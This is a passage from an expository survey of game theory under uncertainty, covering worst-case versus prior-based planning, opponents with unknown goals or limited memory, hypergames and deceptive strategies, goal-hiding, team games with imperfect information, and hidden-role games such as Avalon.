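| The player plans for | Loss limit if $q = 0.2$ | Loss limit if $q = 0.5$ | Loss limit if $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.2$ | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A player who plans for even odds has the same limit under both tables, so they need no prior. Someone who favours priors can point to the first column, where this cautious player gives up 0.09 per round to guard against a table that is usually not in force. They can also note that an error of 0.1 in the prior raises the limit by only 0.01. Someone who favours worst-case guarantees can point to the last column, where the confident player's limit is more than twice the cautious player's.

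Several research programmes take a cautious approach and plan for the worst case. Shimkin and Shwartz (1996), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games*, look for strategies that maximise the uninformed player's worst-case total reward for every possible state of nature. Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), in *Robust game theory*, drop Harsanyi's assumption of a known distribution and let each player prepare for the worst payoffs within a given range. They prove that every finite game with a bounded range has an equilibrium of this kind. Such a game may not have an ex post equilibrium, the older prior-free alternative, in which no player would want to change its strategy even after learning the true payoffs.

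One practical reason for worst-case play, given by Koller and Pfeffer, is that an optimal randomised strategy does no worse if the opponent discovers it. Game-playing programs need this protection because opponents can read their code or work out how they play by testing them. But the guarantee covers only the opponent's choices. If the game tree contains a prior, the strategy is optimised for that prior and can do badly if the prior is wrong.

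Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, raises an objection to averaging itself, in the context of how heavily players weigh early rounds against late ones. Several plausible weightings can be averaged into one, but if they belong to different members of a group, the average may represent none of them. Neyman cites a result that no single time-consistent preference can combine the members' preferences while respecting unanimity and giving no member sole control. The alternative is a strategy that does nearly as well as possible under every weighting in a set. Neyman proves that such strategies exist in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, provided the weightings are close enough together. Possible goals are rarely that close; at a fork, for example, one goal may require going left and another going right.

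If an opponent fixed the win condition and knows that the player is planning for $p = 0.2$, it can choose $A$ every time, and only the cap of 0.64 protects the player. A defender of priors would include this opponent's choice in the model. Solving the enlarged game then gives the worst prior for the player, which here is even odds, and the same limit of 0.25 that the cautious player reached without a prior. The two approaches therefore agree in this game when an opponent chooses the win condition.

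They differ when nobody hostile chose the goal and nobody knows the odds. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) takes a middle course by assuming players know only that the true distribution belongs to some set. In the first game, a player might be confident that the probability of $A$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Planning for 0.3 limits the player's loss to 0.21 across that range, compared with 0.25 for a player who assumes nothing. But if the true probability is 0.8, the limit rises to 0.41.

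## What if the opponent pursues an unknown goal of its own?

A sure-winning strategy wins against everything the opponent might do, so a player who has one doesn't need to know what the opponent wants. Not knowing the opponent's goal hurts only a player without such a strategy, because knowing it might have let that player predict the opponent's moves and win.

In a small example, Player 1 picks X or Y. The opponent sees the choice and picks x1 or x2 after X and y1 or y2 after Y. The opponent is one of two types, and Player 1 doesn't know which.

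| Final position | Player 1 | Opponent of type 1 | Opponent of type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | wins | wins | loses |
| x2 | loses | loses | wins |
| y1 | wins | loses | wins |
| y2 | loses | wins | loses |

If Player 1 knows the opponent is type 1, it picks X. The opponent then goes to x1 to achieve its own goal, and both win. Against type 2, Player 1 picks Y, and both win at y1. If Player 1 doesn't know the opponent's type, it can't guarantee a win, because X loses to type 2 and Y loses to type 1.

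If Player 1 chooses between X and Y by flipping a fair coin, Player 1 wins half the time against either type. Player 1 would never win against an opponent who only wanted Player 1 to lose, because that opponent would answer X with x2 and Y with y2. So Player 1 benefits from knowing that the opponent has one of these two goals, even without knowing which.

Asking the opponent for its type doesn't help. Each type can reach one position where it wins after X and another where it wins after Y, so the opponent loses nothing by lying, and Player 1 has no reason to believe its answer.

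### Watching before choosing

In the example, the opponent moves only after Player 1 has committed to X or Y. Suppose Player 1 has a third option, Z, which lets the opponent make one of two harmless moves and then returns the game to the start. If the two types would move differently at Z, Player 1 can go there first, see which type it is facing, and then pick X or Y. Player 1 is then sure to win, as long as the opponent is one of the two types.

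Asta and Avni describe a game of this kind, in which the opponent follows one of $k$ known "colours". A position consists of a state and the set of colours that the opponent's moves have not yet ruled out, so a graph with $n$ states has up to $n \cdot 2^k$ positions. Even so, they prove that deciding whether Player 1 has a sure win is only NP-complete, for both reachability and parity objectives.

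Most of those positions can never occur under any one strategy. Once Player 1's strategy is fixed, the play can branch only where the remaining colours prescribe different next moves. Each branch keeps only the colours that prescribe its move, so no colour is in two branches. The possible sets of colours therefore form a tree with at most $k$ leaves and at most $2k-1$ sets in total. With 50 colours, at most 99 of the $2^{50}$ subsets can occur. A strategy is then short enough to write down and check in polynomial time.

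The hardness proof uses the secret-clause game from the zero-sum case, with a colour for each clause and Player 1 setting all the variables.

If a colour allows the opponent several moves, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. This version is often the realistic one. On a warehouse grid, many shortest routes usually lead to the same package, so a robot's destination does not determine its next turn. In another variant, the old robot can choose a new package after each delivery, so what the new robot has learned goes out of date. This variant is still NP-complete for reachability objectives.

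A player who knows how often each colour occurs can maximize its chance of winning. In one of Asta and Avni's examples, the opponent is red with probability $\tfrac12$, blue with probability $\tfrac13$ and green with probability $\tfrac16$. Player 1 can tell blue from the other two by watching first, but red and green behave alike until it is too late. It therefore wins if the opponent is blue, and otherwise plays as if the opponent were red. Its overall chance of winning is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac56$. Asta and Avni find the best strategy with an integer linear program (a set of linear constraints whose variables must be 0 or 1) whose size is polynomial in the size of the game.

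### When the objectives are known

Each type in the X/Y game had one sensible reply to each choice. In longer games, or with several opponents, a goal-directed opponent's behavior is harder to predict. Rational synthesis addresses this problem when all the players' objectives are known. The system, acting as Player 1, announces its strategy, and the other players respond with strategies that form an equilibrium.

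In a Nash equilibrium, no player can turn a loss into a win by changing only its own strategy, but the equilibrium can depend on empty threats. For example, one robot might give way forever because another would otherwise crash into it, even though the crash would ruin the second robot's delivery. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history.

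The problem has two versions. In the cooperative version, the system succeeds if it wins in at least one equilibrium, since the other players are assumed to go along with it. In the non-cooperative version, the system must win in every equilibrium its strategy allows. The difference matters when an opponent is indifferent between outcomes. If an opponent won at both x1 and x2, picking X would solve only the cooperative version.

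*The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* solves the second version with a game of imperfect information between two provers and a challenger. The first prover plays the system's strategy. The challenger picks a response from the other players that makes the system lose, and the second prover tries to show that this response is not an equilibrium. The first prover must not see the exchange between the other two, because it could then adjust the system's strategy, which should be fixed in advance.

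For parity objectives, the method takes time exponential in the size of the graph and doubly exponential in the number of players. If the number of players is fixed, it takes exponential time, or polynomial time for reachability objectives.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) doesn't assume that the players know the transition probabilities, and has them learn their strategies through repeated play, but it still takes every player's objective as input. If an objective is wrong, a player can do worse than by choosing at random. In the X/Y game, a player who mistakes type 2 for type 1 picks X and is certain to lose, while a coin toss would have won half the time.

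### An opponent with a short memory

One can assume limits on the opponent's abilities without assuming anything about its goal. *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2020) gives the example of a robot that shares a workspace with a person. The person's goal is unknown, and they could block the robot forever if they wanted to, so the robot has no sure win in the usual sense. But someone busy with their own task doesn't react to the robot's internal state or follow an endlessly complicated plan.

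In their model, it is the opponent who has partial sight. Each state has a public part, which both players see, and a private part, which only Player 1 sees. The opponent's strategy is a function

$$S : V^{\text{public}} \times M \to \Sigma \times M, \qquad M = \{1, \ldots, k\}.$$

The opponent's strategy takes the current public state and one of $k$ memory values, and gives the opponent's next move and memory value. An opponent with $k = 1$ is memoryless. Player 1 sees and remembers everything, and has a sure win if it can beat every opponent strategy of this form, whatever goal that strategy serves.

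The limit on the opponent's memory can help Player 1, because the opponent can no longer count the rounds. As before, limiting only the opponent's sight would not help.

In the box game where the opponent hides the prize again after every miss, an opponent with unlimited memory can avoid any fixed sequence of guesses. Against an opponent with $k$ memory values who sees the same thing in every round, Player 1 opens box A up to $k$ times and then opens box B. To escape, the opponent would have to hide the prize in B for $k$ rounds and then in A. But in round $k+1$ its memory value must be one it has already used, so it hides the prize in B again. Player 1 therefore finds the prize within $k+1$ guesses.

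Deciding whether Player 1 has a sure win against a memoryless opponent is PSPACE-complete for reachability, safety and parity objectives. Deciding whether the opponent has a sure win is only NP-complete, because its strategy is a short list of moves, one per public state, which an algorithm can guess and then check.

Polynomial memory is enough to solve Player 1's problem because a memoryless opponent always makes the same move at the same public state. Once Player 1 has seen that move, it can predict the opponent there for the rest of the game. Between discoveries, it travels through states where it already knows every reply, which takes at most $n$ moves in a game with $n$ states. Raju and colleagues show that if Player 1 can win at all, it can win within a number of rounds proportional to $n^2$. An algorithm can explore a game of that length one line of play at a time.

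The hardness proof again uses a quantified Boolean formula. Player 1 sets the "for some" variables and the opponent sets the others. The game goes through all the variables once per clause, checking one clause each time, so the proof needs both players to repeat the same values on every pass. A memoryless opponent has to repeat its values if it keeps seeing the same public states. To make Player 1 repeat its own, Raju and colleagues give the opponent an extra move called *exit*, which loses the game for the opponent on the first pass but wins it on any later pass.

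As long as Player 1 repeats its values, the opponent sees only public states where it has already made a move other than *exit*, so it cannot exit. If Player 1 changes a value, the opponent reaches a new public state, and its fixed move there could be *exit*. Player 1 can't rule this out, so it has to repeat its first assignment, and it has a sure win exactly when the formula is true.

The problem remains PSPACE-hard with larger memories. It stays in PSPACE if $k$ is written in unary, so that the input grows with the memory. If $k$ is written in binary, a short input can specify all the memory the opponent could use, and the problem becomes EXPTIME-hard, like the ordinary game with imperfect information.

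Another game in the paper shows how much memory an opponent with partial sight may need. Player 1 secretly picks one of the first $n$ primes, makes $N$ visible moves, and then reveals the prime. The opponent has to give the remainder when $N$ is divided by that prime. For the first ten primes, the graph needs only 129 states to track the remainder for the chosen prime. The opponent doesn't know the prime while counting, so it has to track all ten remainders, which have 6,469,693,230 possible combinations.

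The guarantee depends on Player 1 assuming the right limit on the opponent's memory. In the box game, an opponent with one more memory value than Player 1 assumed can defeat the plan by hiding the prize in B for $k$ rounds and then in A. Raju and colleagues also assume that the opponent reacts only to things in the model, which is false of a person who changes course because the phone rings.

### When the opponent has the wrong picture of the game

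So far, Player 1 hasn't known the opponent's goal. The opponent can be just as ignorant of Player 1's goal, and Player 1 may be able to exploit that. Hypergames, which Bennett introduced in 1977, model such situations by giving each player its own version of the game to solve. The versions may differ in who is playing, which moves exist, or what counts as a win.

In Harsanyi's model, players know the full list of possibilities and agree on the odds. Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, point out that hypergames don't require such agreement, so a player may be wrong without suspecting it.

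Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, distinguish several levels:

- At level 0, all players see the same game.
- At level 1, their versions differ but nobody is aware of it.
- At level 2, at least one player knows that the versions differ and has a model of the version another player is using.
- At level 3, a player also models what another player believes about someone else's version.

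Their survey stops there, partly because people seldom reason more than three levels deep. It illustrates the idea with rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors is allowed. Under the usual rules for who beats whom, that player should always choose paper, which beats rock and ties with itself. At level 1, the other player doesn't know this and chooses among all three at random. At level 2, it chooses scissors and wins every time.

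In a graph game from *Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020), Player 1 has to reach state 5, but the opponent believes the target is state 2. At state 4, the opponent can go to 3 or 5. Going to 3 would let it keep Player 1 away from 5 forever. But the opponent thinks Player 1 could force its way from 3 to 2, so it goes to 5, and Player 1 wins. Kulkarni and colleagues call a strategy stealthy if, until the win is secure, Player 1 makes only moves that would be sensible in the game the opponent believes it is playing.

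Kulkarni and Fu found that deception is less useful when the opponent knows the target but doesn't know about some of Player 1's moves, because deception then never gives Player 1 a sure win that honest play would not. Such an opponent may mistake a dangerous move for a safe one, but every safe move still looks safe to it. It might choose a safe move every time, so Player 1 can't rely on a mistake for a sure win. In *Deceptive Labeling*, by contrast, the safe move looked like a losing one, so a rational opponent avoided it.

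Deception can still give Player 1 an almost-sure win. If an opponent keeps choosing at random between two moves that both look safe, it will eventually make the dangerous one with probability 1. Player 1 must not use its secret move before then, because that would warn the opponent.

### Steering the opponent's guesses

An opponent may also know that it doesn't know Player 1's goal and try to infer it from Player 1's moves. *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. Player 1 has a task written in temporal logic, which describes the order in which things must happen. The opponent has a list of hypotheses about the task and changes its current hypothesis $x$ as it watches Player 1.

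The model is a level-2 hypergame. The opponent takes its current hypothesis to be Player 1's objective and solves the corresponding zero-sum game $\mathcal{G}(x)$. Player 1 knows how the opponent forms its hypotheses and plays a best response to the opponent's resulting strategy. The solution concept is subjective rationalizability. Each player's strategy is a best response, in the game as that player sees it, to the strategy it expects from the other. That expected strategy must itself be a best response in the game the player believes the other is playing.

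Player 1 can then treat the opponent as part of the environment. It predicts what the opponent would do under each hypothesis the opponent might hold, which turns the game into a Markov decision process. Each state records the position, Player 1's progress on its task, the opponent's current hypothesis and any recent history the opponent uses to update it. Player 1 chooses its moves partly to influence that hypothesis. The method requires a finite list of hypotheses and a single predicted strategy for each.

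In the case study, a robot on a grid must visit regions A and C without entering region B before C. An observer can place one trap in any of four cells and move it after every step. The observer doesn't know the full task, and guesses from the robot's last two steps which region it is heading for. The robot completed its task 97.23% of the time, compared with 33.55% when the observer knew the task and both played their equilibrium strategies.

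The observer's ignorance explains only part of that gap. In the first case the robot also knew exactly how the observer drew its conclusions, so the 97.23% figure applies to an opponent who reasons just as the robot expects. The observer also put its trap wherever it would best protect the region it thought was next, which let the robot mislead it. The study did not test an observer who guarded against several possible tasks at once.

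Li, Ma and colleagues accept that the plan depends on a correct model of the opponent, and add a statistical test to warn the robot when the model no longer fits. In a trial on a second grid, the observer behaved as predicted for four steps and then placed its traps at random. The test warned the robot at the seventh step. Random behaviour is easy to detect when the model predicts a single action in each situation. But an observer that had seen through the deception could avoid detection by acting as predicted until it could catch the robot.

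### Winning without revealing the goal

Player 1's chance of learning the opponent's goal by watching depends on whether the opponent can hide it. In *Strategies and Equilibria on Indistinguishability of Winning Objectives and Related Decision Problems*, Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024) treat hiding a goal as a privacy problem. For example, a shopper's purchases may reveal an illness.

The first example is a spy who has to contact Alice infinitely often without revealing that she is an accomplice. An observer sees every contact, learns that the spy has succeeded, and knows that success means contacting at least one accomplice infinitely often. The set of accomplices could in principle be any of the eight subsets of Alice, Bob and Chris, including the empty set.

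| People the spy keeps contacting | Sets of accomplices the observer can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Alice only | 4 |
| Alice and Bob in turn | 6 |
| Alice, Bob and Chris in turn | 7 |

All three strategies win, but the last one reveals only that the spy has at least one accomplice.

In general, a strategy is $\mathsf{O}$-indistinguishable, for a set $\mathsf{O}$ of possible objectives, if the observer can never exclude any member of $\mathsf{O}$, whatever the other players do. If the observer sees the whole play and knows who won, a strategy that wins for the true objective $\varphi$ hides it in this sense exactly when

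$$\text{every play consistent with the strategy lies in } \varphi \cap \bigcap_{\psi \in \mathsf{O}} \psi.$$

If a winning play failed some objective in $\mathsf{O}$, the observer could rule out that objective as the goal. A player who wants to hide its goal among several others therefore has to achieve them all, just like a player who doesn't know which of them is in force. An opponent who can do this never has to reveal its goal to Player 1.

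The complexity of finding such a strategy depends on the kind of objective.

| Objectives | Is there a strategy that wins and hides the goal? |
|---|---|
| Büchi or co-Büchi | P-complete |
| Streett | coNP-complete |
| Rabin | PSPACE-complete |
| Muller | P-complete |

A Streett objective is a list of conditions of the form "if this happens infinitely often, so does that", all of which must hold. A web server that must keep sending pages as long as requests keep arriving has a Streett objective with one condition. Rabin objectives are the complements of Streett objectives. A Muller objective lists every set of states that the play is allowed to visit infinitely often. This list can be exponentially long, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the list's length may still be slow.

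A player who doesn't insist on winning can also hide its objective from an observer who sees the play and the result. It is enough that every play satisfies all the objectives or none of them, because a win or a loss then fits every objective equally well. For Büchi objectives, Nakanishi and colleagues show that this problem is in coNP and is P-hard.

An observer who knows the graph can also reason from what the player did not do. Suppose one road leads to the first town, another to the second, and neither leads back. If a player whose goal is unknown takes the first road, the observer can conclude that the player wasn't simply trying to reach the second town, since it could have gone there. This assumes that a player who has a winning strategy uses one.

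When several players want to hide their goals, Nakanishi and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which no player can add to the observer's list of possible objectives by changing only its own strategy. They show that if the observer assumes only that losing players had no winning strategy, an algorithm can decide whether such an equilibrium exists. It is not known whether an algorithm can still decide this when the observer also assumes that any winner who had a winning strategy used it.

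Their proof relies on another idea that applies directly to unknown goals. They ask whether some combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium for several lists of the players' objectives at once. If it is, no player has a reason to deviate, whichever of these lists is true. Their algorithm guesses which states the play will visit. For each of these states and each list, it checks whether the player who moves there could force a win from that point. If so, the play must satisfy that player's objective. It then looks for a path that meets all these requirements.

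The X/Y game has no such combination. At each of the four final positions, one of the two types has lost and could have won with its other move.

The observer in this work only watches. Nakanishi and colleagues leave for future work the case where the observer also plays and chooses its moves to find out the others' goals.

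## What happens when partners who see different things must win together?

Partners who share an objective can agree on a joint plan before play begins, and neither has a reason to mislead the other. But once play starts, each may see a different part of the state. They win only if their moves fit together, so each has to predict the moves of a partner who may have seen something different.

### Two partners with one bit each

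Suppose an opponent sets two bits to 00, 10 or 11. Partner 1 sees only the first bit, Partner 2 sees only the second, and they can't talk. Each then chooses *go* or *stay*. To win, both must stay at 00, both must go at 11, and both must make the same choice at 10.

A single player who saw both bits could always win, but the partners can't guarantee a win. To win at 00, both have to stay, so each has to stay whenever it sees a 0. At 10, Partner 2 sees a 0 and stays, so Partner 1 has to stay too. But Partner 1 sees a 1 at both 10 and 11, so it also stays at 11, where staying loses.

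The partners' knowledge sets do not show the problem. At 11, Partner 2 knows both bits and Partner 1 has the knowledge set {10, 11}. Going together is safe at both 10 and 11, so both partners know it is safe. But Partner 1 doesn't know whether Partner 2 knows this, because at 10 Partner 2 would see a 0 and could not rule out 00.

More levels of knowledge may not help either. In an old puzzle, two generals on separate hills must attack together but can communicate only through messengers, who may be captured. If the first general proposes attacking at dawn, he needs a confirmation, the second general needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the generals always need one more. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) turns this puzzle into a graph game with a loop. For any number $n$, there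 is a version in which the partners have $n$ levels of knowledge that a move is safe and still can't rely on each other to make it.

The partners lack common knowledge, which would require that both know the fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end. We can test for it by linking any two histories that look the same to at least one partner. A fact is common knowledge at a history if it holds at every history that a chain of links can reach from there. In the bit game, Partner 1 can't distinguish 11 from 10, and Partner 2 can't distinguish 10 from 00, so a chain leads from 11 to 00, where going loses.

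The partners don't have to reason through these levels during play, because each partner's strategy chooses moves based only on that partner's own record. But whoever designs the joint plan has to make it work along every such chain.

### Computing what partners know about each other

To be sure of winning, a single player with a visible objective needs to remember only its current knowledge set. Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg (2022), in *Knowledge-based strategies for multi-agent teams playing against Nature*, show that this is not always enough for teams. In their example, two robots grab a cup of acid, and their grip may be good or bad. Squeezing together makes a bad grip good. They must then lift at the same moment or the cup spills. Only robot 0 has a sensor that detects whether the grip is good.

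Grabbing, squeezing once and lifting always works. But if the first grip is good, robot 0 has the knowledge set {*good*} both before and after the squeeze, yet it must squeeze the first time and lift the second. Robot 1 doesn't know that the grip is good until after the squeeze, so robot 0 can choose correctly if it also tracks what robot 1 knows.

Gurov and colleagues compute this kind of knowledge with a multi-agent subset construction, which has four steps.

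1. Make a separate one-player game for each partner, with the other partners' moves treated as part of the environment.
2. Apply the ordinary subset construction to each of these games.
3. Combine the results into one game whose states list a knowledge set for every partner, leaving out combinations with no state in common.
4. Let each partner see only its own knowledge set.

The result is another team game with imperfect information, so the construction can be repeated. The first pass gives what each partner knows about the state, the second gives what each knows about the others' knowledge, and each further pass adds one level. For the cup game, the second pass is enough to find a winning plan, and the third produces the same graph, so the process can stop. When the graphs stop changing, an algorithm can decide whether any amount of such knowledge would let the team win. In other games,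 the graphs may keep changing with every pass.

### Why no algorithm can solve every team game

Peterson and Reif proved in 1979 that no algorithm can decide whether two partners with different partial views can surely reach a target. Pnueli and Rosner proved a similar result in 1990 for the synthesis of distributed systems. Neither result relies on chance, unlike the earlier undecidability results for parity objectives. Chatterjee and Doyen note in *Games with a Weak Adversary* (2014) that the problem is undecidable even with a safety objective.

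The main idea is to make the partners write out the run of a Turing machine without knowing which part the opponent is checking. One way to do this is like questioning two suspects in separate rooms.

Take a machine that starts on an empty tape. In each round, the opponent privately tells each partner to move one cell to the right, move forward one time step, or wait. So each partner always has a place $(c, t)$, meaning cell $c$ of the tape at time $t$. The two places must stay within one cell and one time step of each other. At a moment of its choosing, the opponent asks both partners what their cell $c$ and its two neighbours contained at their time $t$, including the position and internal state of the machine's head if it was on one of those cells.

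The partners lose if their answers conflict:

- At the same place, the answers must be identical.
- At neighbouring cells, they must agree wherever they overlap.
- At the same cell one time step apart, the later content of that cell must follow from the earlier answer by the machine's rules.

They also lose if an answer misdescribes the starting tape or shows that the machine has halted.

If the machine never halts, the partners win by reporting its true run. If it does halt, they would have to lie at some point. The starting tape is fixed, and a chain of these comparisons connects it to every later place, so any false account breaks a rule somewhere. Each partner knows its own place but not which nearby place the other has, so they can't adjust their lies to the comparison being made. They therefore have a sure win exactly when the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for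 every machine.

In the EXPTIME-hardness proof for a single player, the size of the graph limited the length of the machine's tape. Here the partners themselves keep track of the places, and the graph only needs to store the difference between those places, so the tape and the running time can be unlimited.

The result means that no algorithm can solve every team game, but ordinary ones may still be solvable. Berwanger and Mathew cite a survey by Muscholl and Walukiewicz, who found no evidence that the constructions used in such proofs occur in real systems, but also no systematic reason why they couldn't.

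### When one partner sees everything the other sees

The questioning game is much easier if Partner 1 also hears the instructions to Partner 2. Because the partners agreed on a plan, Partner 1 then knows what Partner 2 will answer and can give any answer that fits. Their answers no longer have to describe one consistent run, so a machine that halts after many steps doesn't defeat them.

More generally, an algorithm exists if the partners can be put in order so that each sees everything the next one sees. A better-informed partner can then work out what the others know, and the algorithm can reduce the team to a single player by repeated subset constructions. The running time is generally non-elementary, meaning no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it for every number of partners.

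Finkbeiner and Schewe gave a related test for distributed systems in 2005. It checks for an "information fork", where two components can reach a situation where neither can infer what the other has observed. An algorithm exists for every communication layout without a fork. But the test applies to the layout rather than a particular game, and Berwanger and Mathew point out that a fork may be harmless if the information doesn't matter or the components' knowledge soon converges again.

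### Gaps in common knowledge that close

Berwanger and Mathew use the term "knowledge gap" for a run of rounds in which the current state is not common knowledge. Their own condition requires every gap in every play to end, but does not restrict who sees what. In the cup game, grabbing opens a gap and squeezing closes it, because after squeezing, both robots know that the grip is good and know that they both know.

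When a gap closes, the partners can forget everything that happened before then. An algorithm can therefore treat the gaps as separate small games and combine them into a larger game with perfect information. In each round of the larger game, a coordinator picks a joint plan for the next gap, and the opponent picks one of the results the plan allows. For a parity objective, each result consists of the state at the end of the gap and the smallest priority seen during it.

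If every gap ends, none can last longer than $m^2$ rounds in a game with $m$ states. Gaps can grow quadratically with the number of states. One family of examples has $3k$ states and gaps of $k^2$ rounds, so a graph with 30 states has gaps of 100 rounds.

It is also easy to check whether a game meets the condition, although the definition involves endless levels of knowledge. Berwanger and Mathew prove that the state becomes common knowledge infinitely often in every play exactly when, in every play, there are infinitely many moments at which each partner simply knows the state. An algorithm can check the second property in polynomial time. (The equivalence concerns whole games. Whether common knowledge is ever reached within a given part of a graph is undecidable.)

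Deciding whether the partners have a sure win is then NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time, and it includes all of EXPTIME. If the partners have a sure win, strategies of exponential size are enough to achieve it.

A tiling game shows why the problem remains so hard. The opponent privately gives each partner the coordinates of a cell in a square grid, and each partner names a tile for its cell. The two cells are either the same, in which case the tiles must be identical, or adjacent, in which case the tiles must fit together. The partners have a sure win exactly when the whole grid has a correct tiling. With ten-bit coordinates, the game lasts only 11 rounds, but the grid has more than a million cells. For games that never return to an earlier state, the problem is only PSPACE-complete for one player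 with partial sight, but the tiling game proves that it is NEXPTIME-hard for two partners.

Berwanger and Mathew expect many distributed systems to meet their condition, because developers often build in points where all components synchronise.

### An opponent with weaker sight

What the opponent can observe makes no difference to whether a single player has a sure win, but it can matter when the player has a partner who chooses a strategy after seeing the opponent's. Chatterjee and Doyen study games in which Player 1 fixes a strategy, the opponent fixes one in reply, and a partner, Player 3, then chooses one after seeing both. For example, a firm might write some modules of a program, have a contractor write others without access to all the variables, and then write the rest itself.

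If the opponent sees everything, deciding whether the team can win takes exponential time. If the opponent has partial sight but still sees everything Player 1 sees, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for parity objectives and 2EXPTIME-hard even for reachability. An opponent who sees less can only make winning easier for the team, but an algorithm must also track the opponent's knowledge sets. This makes the game exponentially larger, and solving it as a partial-sight game for Player 1 takes time exponential in that larger size.

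The hardness proof again uses the run of a machine, this time with an exponentially long tape. Player 1 announces the tape's contents one symbol at a time. The opponent can secretly pick a symbol and compare it with the same cell in the machine's next configuration. The graph is too small to count the steps between the two, so the opponent has to count them in binary. Player 3 can secretly check one bit of that count. The opponent can therefore catch a false announcement by Player 1, and Player 3 can catch a false count by the opponent.

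Exponential memory is enough in team games where only one partner has partial sight and the opponent sees everything. If Player 1 sees more than the opponent, the team may need far more. The memory required can be non-elementary even when Player 1 sees everything and only has to reach a target. An algorithm can still decide who wins these games for reachability and safety objectives.

### Not knowing who is on the same side

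In the examples so far, players have known who their partners are. In hidden-role games such as Mafia and Avalon, a loyal majority doesn't know which players are traitors, while the traitors know everyone's role. A loyal player knows its own win condition but not who shares it. The same problem arises in a computer network when an attacker secretly controls some of the machines.

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium for these games by splitting every player into a loyal version and a traitor version. The loyal versions form one team and the traitor versions form the other. Other players can see what a player does but not which version is acting. In a hidden-role equilibrium, the loyal team chooses the joint strategy that does best on average against traitors who know that strategy and reply as well as they can.

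The order matters because the players may exchange messages. If the traitors had to commit first, the loyal players could agree to open with a long random password. The traitors couldn't know it, so they would give themselves away at once.

A simple game shows how much the loyal team can gain from private messages. One of $n$ players is secretly a traitor. Everyone chooses 0 or 1 at the same time, and the loyal players win only if all $n$ choices match.

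| What the players know and can do | Chance that the loyal team wins | With five players |
|---|---|---|
| The traitor is known, and the others can coordinate secretly | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Roles are hidden, with private messages | $1/(n+1)$ | 1/6 |
| Roles are hidden, with public messages or none | $1/2^{n-1}$ | 1/16 |

To reach $\tfrac16$, the players can use a mediator who privately recommends a choice to each of them. The mediator picks at random among the 12 lists of recommendations in which at most one recommendation differs from the rest. Suppose the traitor is told 0. Then six cases are equally likely: everyone was told 0, all four others were told 1, or only one of the four others was told 1. In the last four cases the choices can't all match, so the traitor wins whatever it chooses. In the first two, either choice matches the others in exactly one case, so the loyal team wins one time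 in six.

If fewer than half the players are traitors, the players can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol that computes the recommendations without revealing anyone's private information. Carminati and colleagues prove that the loyal players lose nothing by reporting honestly to the mediator and following its advice. This reduces the problem to an ordinary two-player game between the mediator and the traitors. If the number of players is fixed, an algorithm can find the game's value in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. This result assumes that players can send private messages and that the traitors act as one player. The problem is NP-hard without the first assumption, coNP-hard without the second, and $\Sigma_2^P$-hard without either, which matches the difficulty of facing a team in Li and colleagues' games.

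Information that seems useless can also help the loyal side. Suppose two of three players are loyal, and everyone votes to elect one player, whose side wins. The traitor can act loyal, so the loyal side wins at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose the two loyal role cards carry different marks. Each loyal player announces their mark, and the traitor can copy at most one of them. Any player who is alone in announcing a loyal mark must be loyal, so the two loyal players can elect that player and always win.

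Avalon is a larger test. Players vote on who goes on each mission, and the loyal side needs three successes. A traitor on a mission can make it fail. In some versions, a loyal player called Merlin knows who the traitors are, but the traitors still win if they identify Merlin at the end. Other roles complicate this. Merlin can't see a traitor called Mordred, and a loyal player called Percival sees Merlin and the traitor Morgana without knowing which is which. Carminati and colleagues calculated the exact probability that the loyal side wins.

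| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 0.558 | too large to solve |

The values for no special roles and for Merlin alone match those Christiano worked out by hand in 2018. With Merlin alone, the loyal side does as well as if it always won the missions and the traitors then guessed at random which loyal player was Merlin. There are three loyal players in the smaller game and four in the larger.

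With five players and two Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing about the traitors. The value is still higher than the 0.2 expected from multiplying 0.3, the value without special roles, by the two-thirds chance that a random guess misses Merlin. It is higher because having one distinguishable loyal player helps the team coordinate, as the marked cards did.

If everyone knew the roles, the loyal side would always win Avalon. Hiding them reduces its chance of winning to 0.3 in the basic five-player game, a factor of about 3.3. Carminati and colleagues prove that in games the loyal side always wins when roles are known, this factor can be as large as $\binom{n}{k}$ with $n$ players and $k$ traitors, or 10 with five players and two traitors. In the worst case, the loyal players can do no better than guess at the start who is on which side.

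People around a table usually talk in public and can't run cryptographic protocols. Carminati and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can find the value of a hidden-role game when all messages are public.
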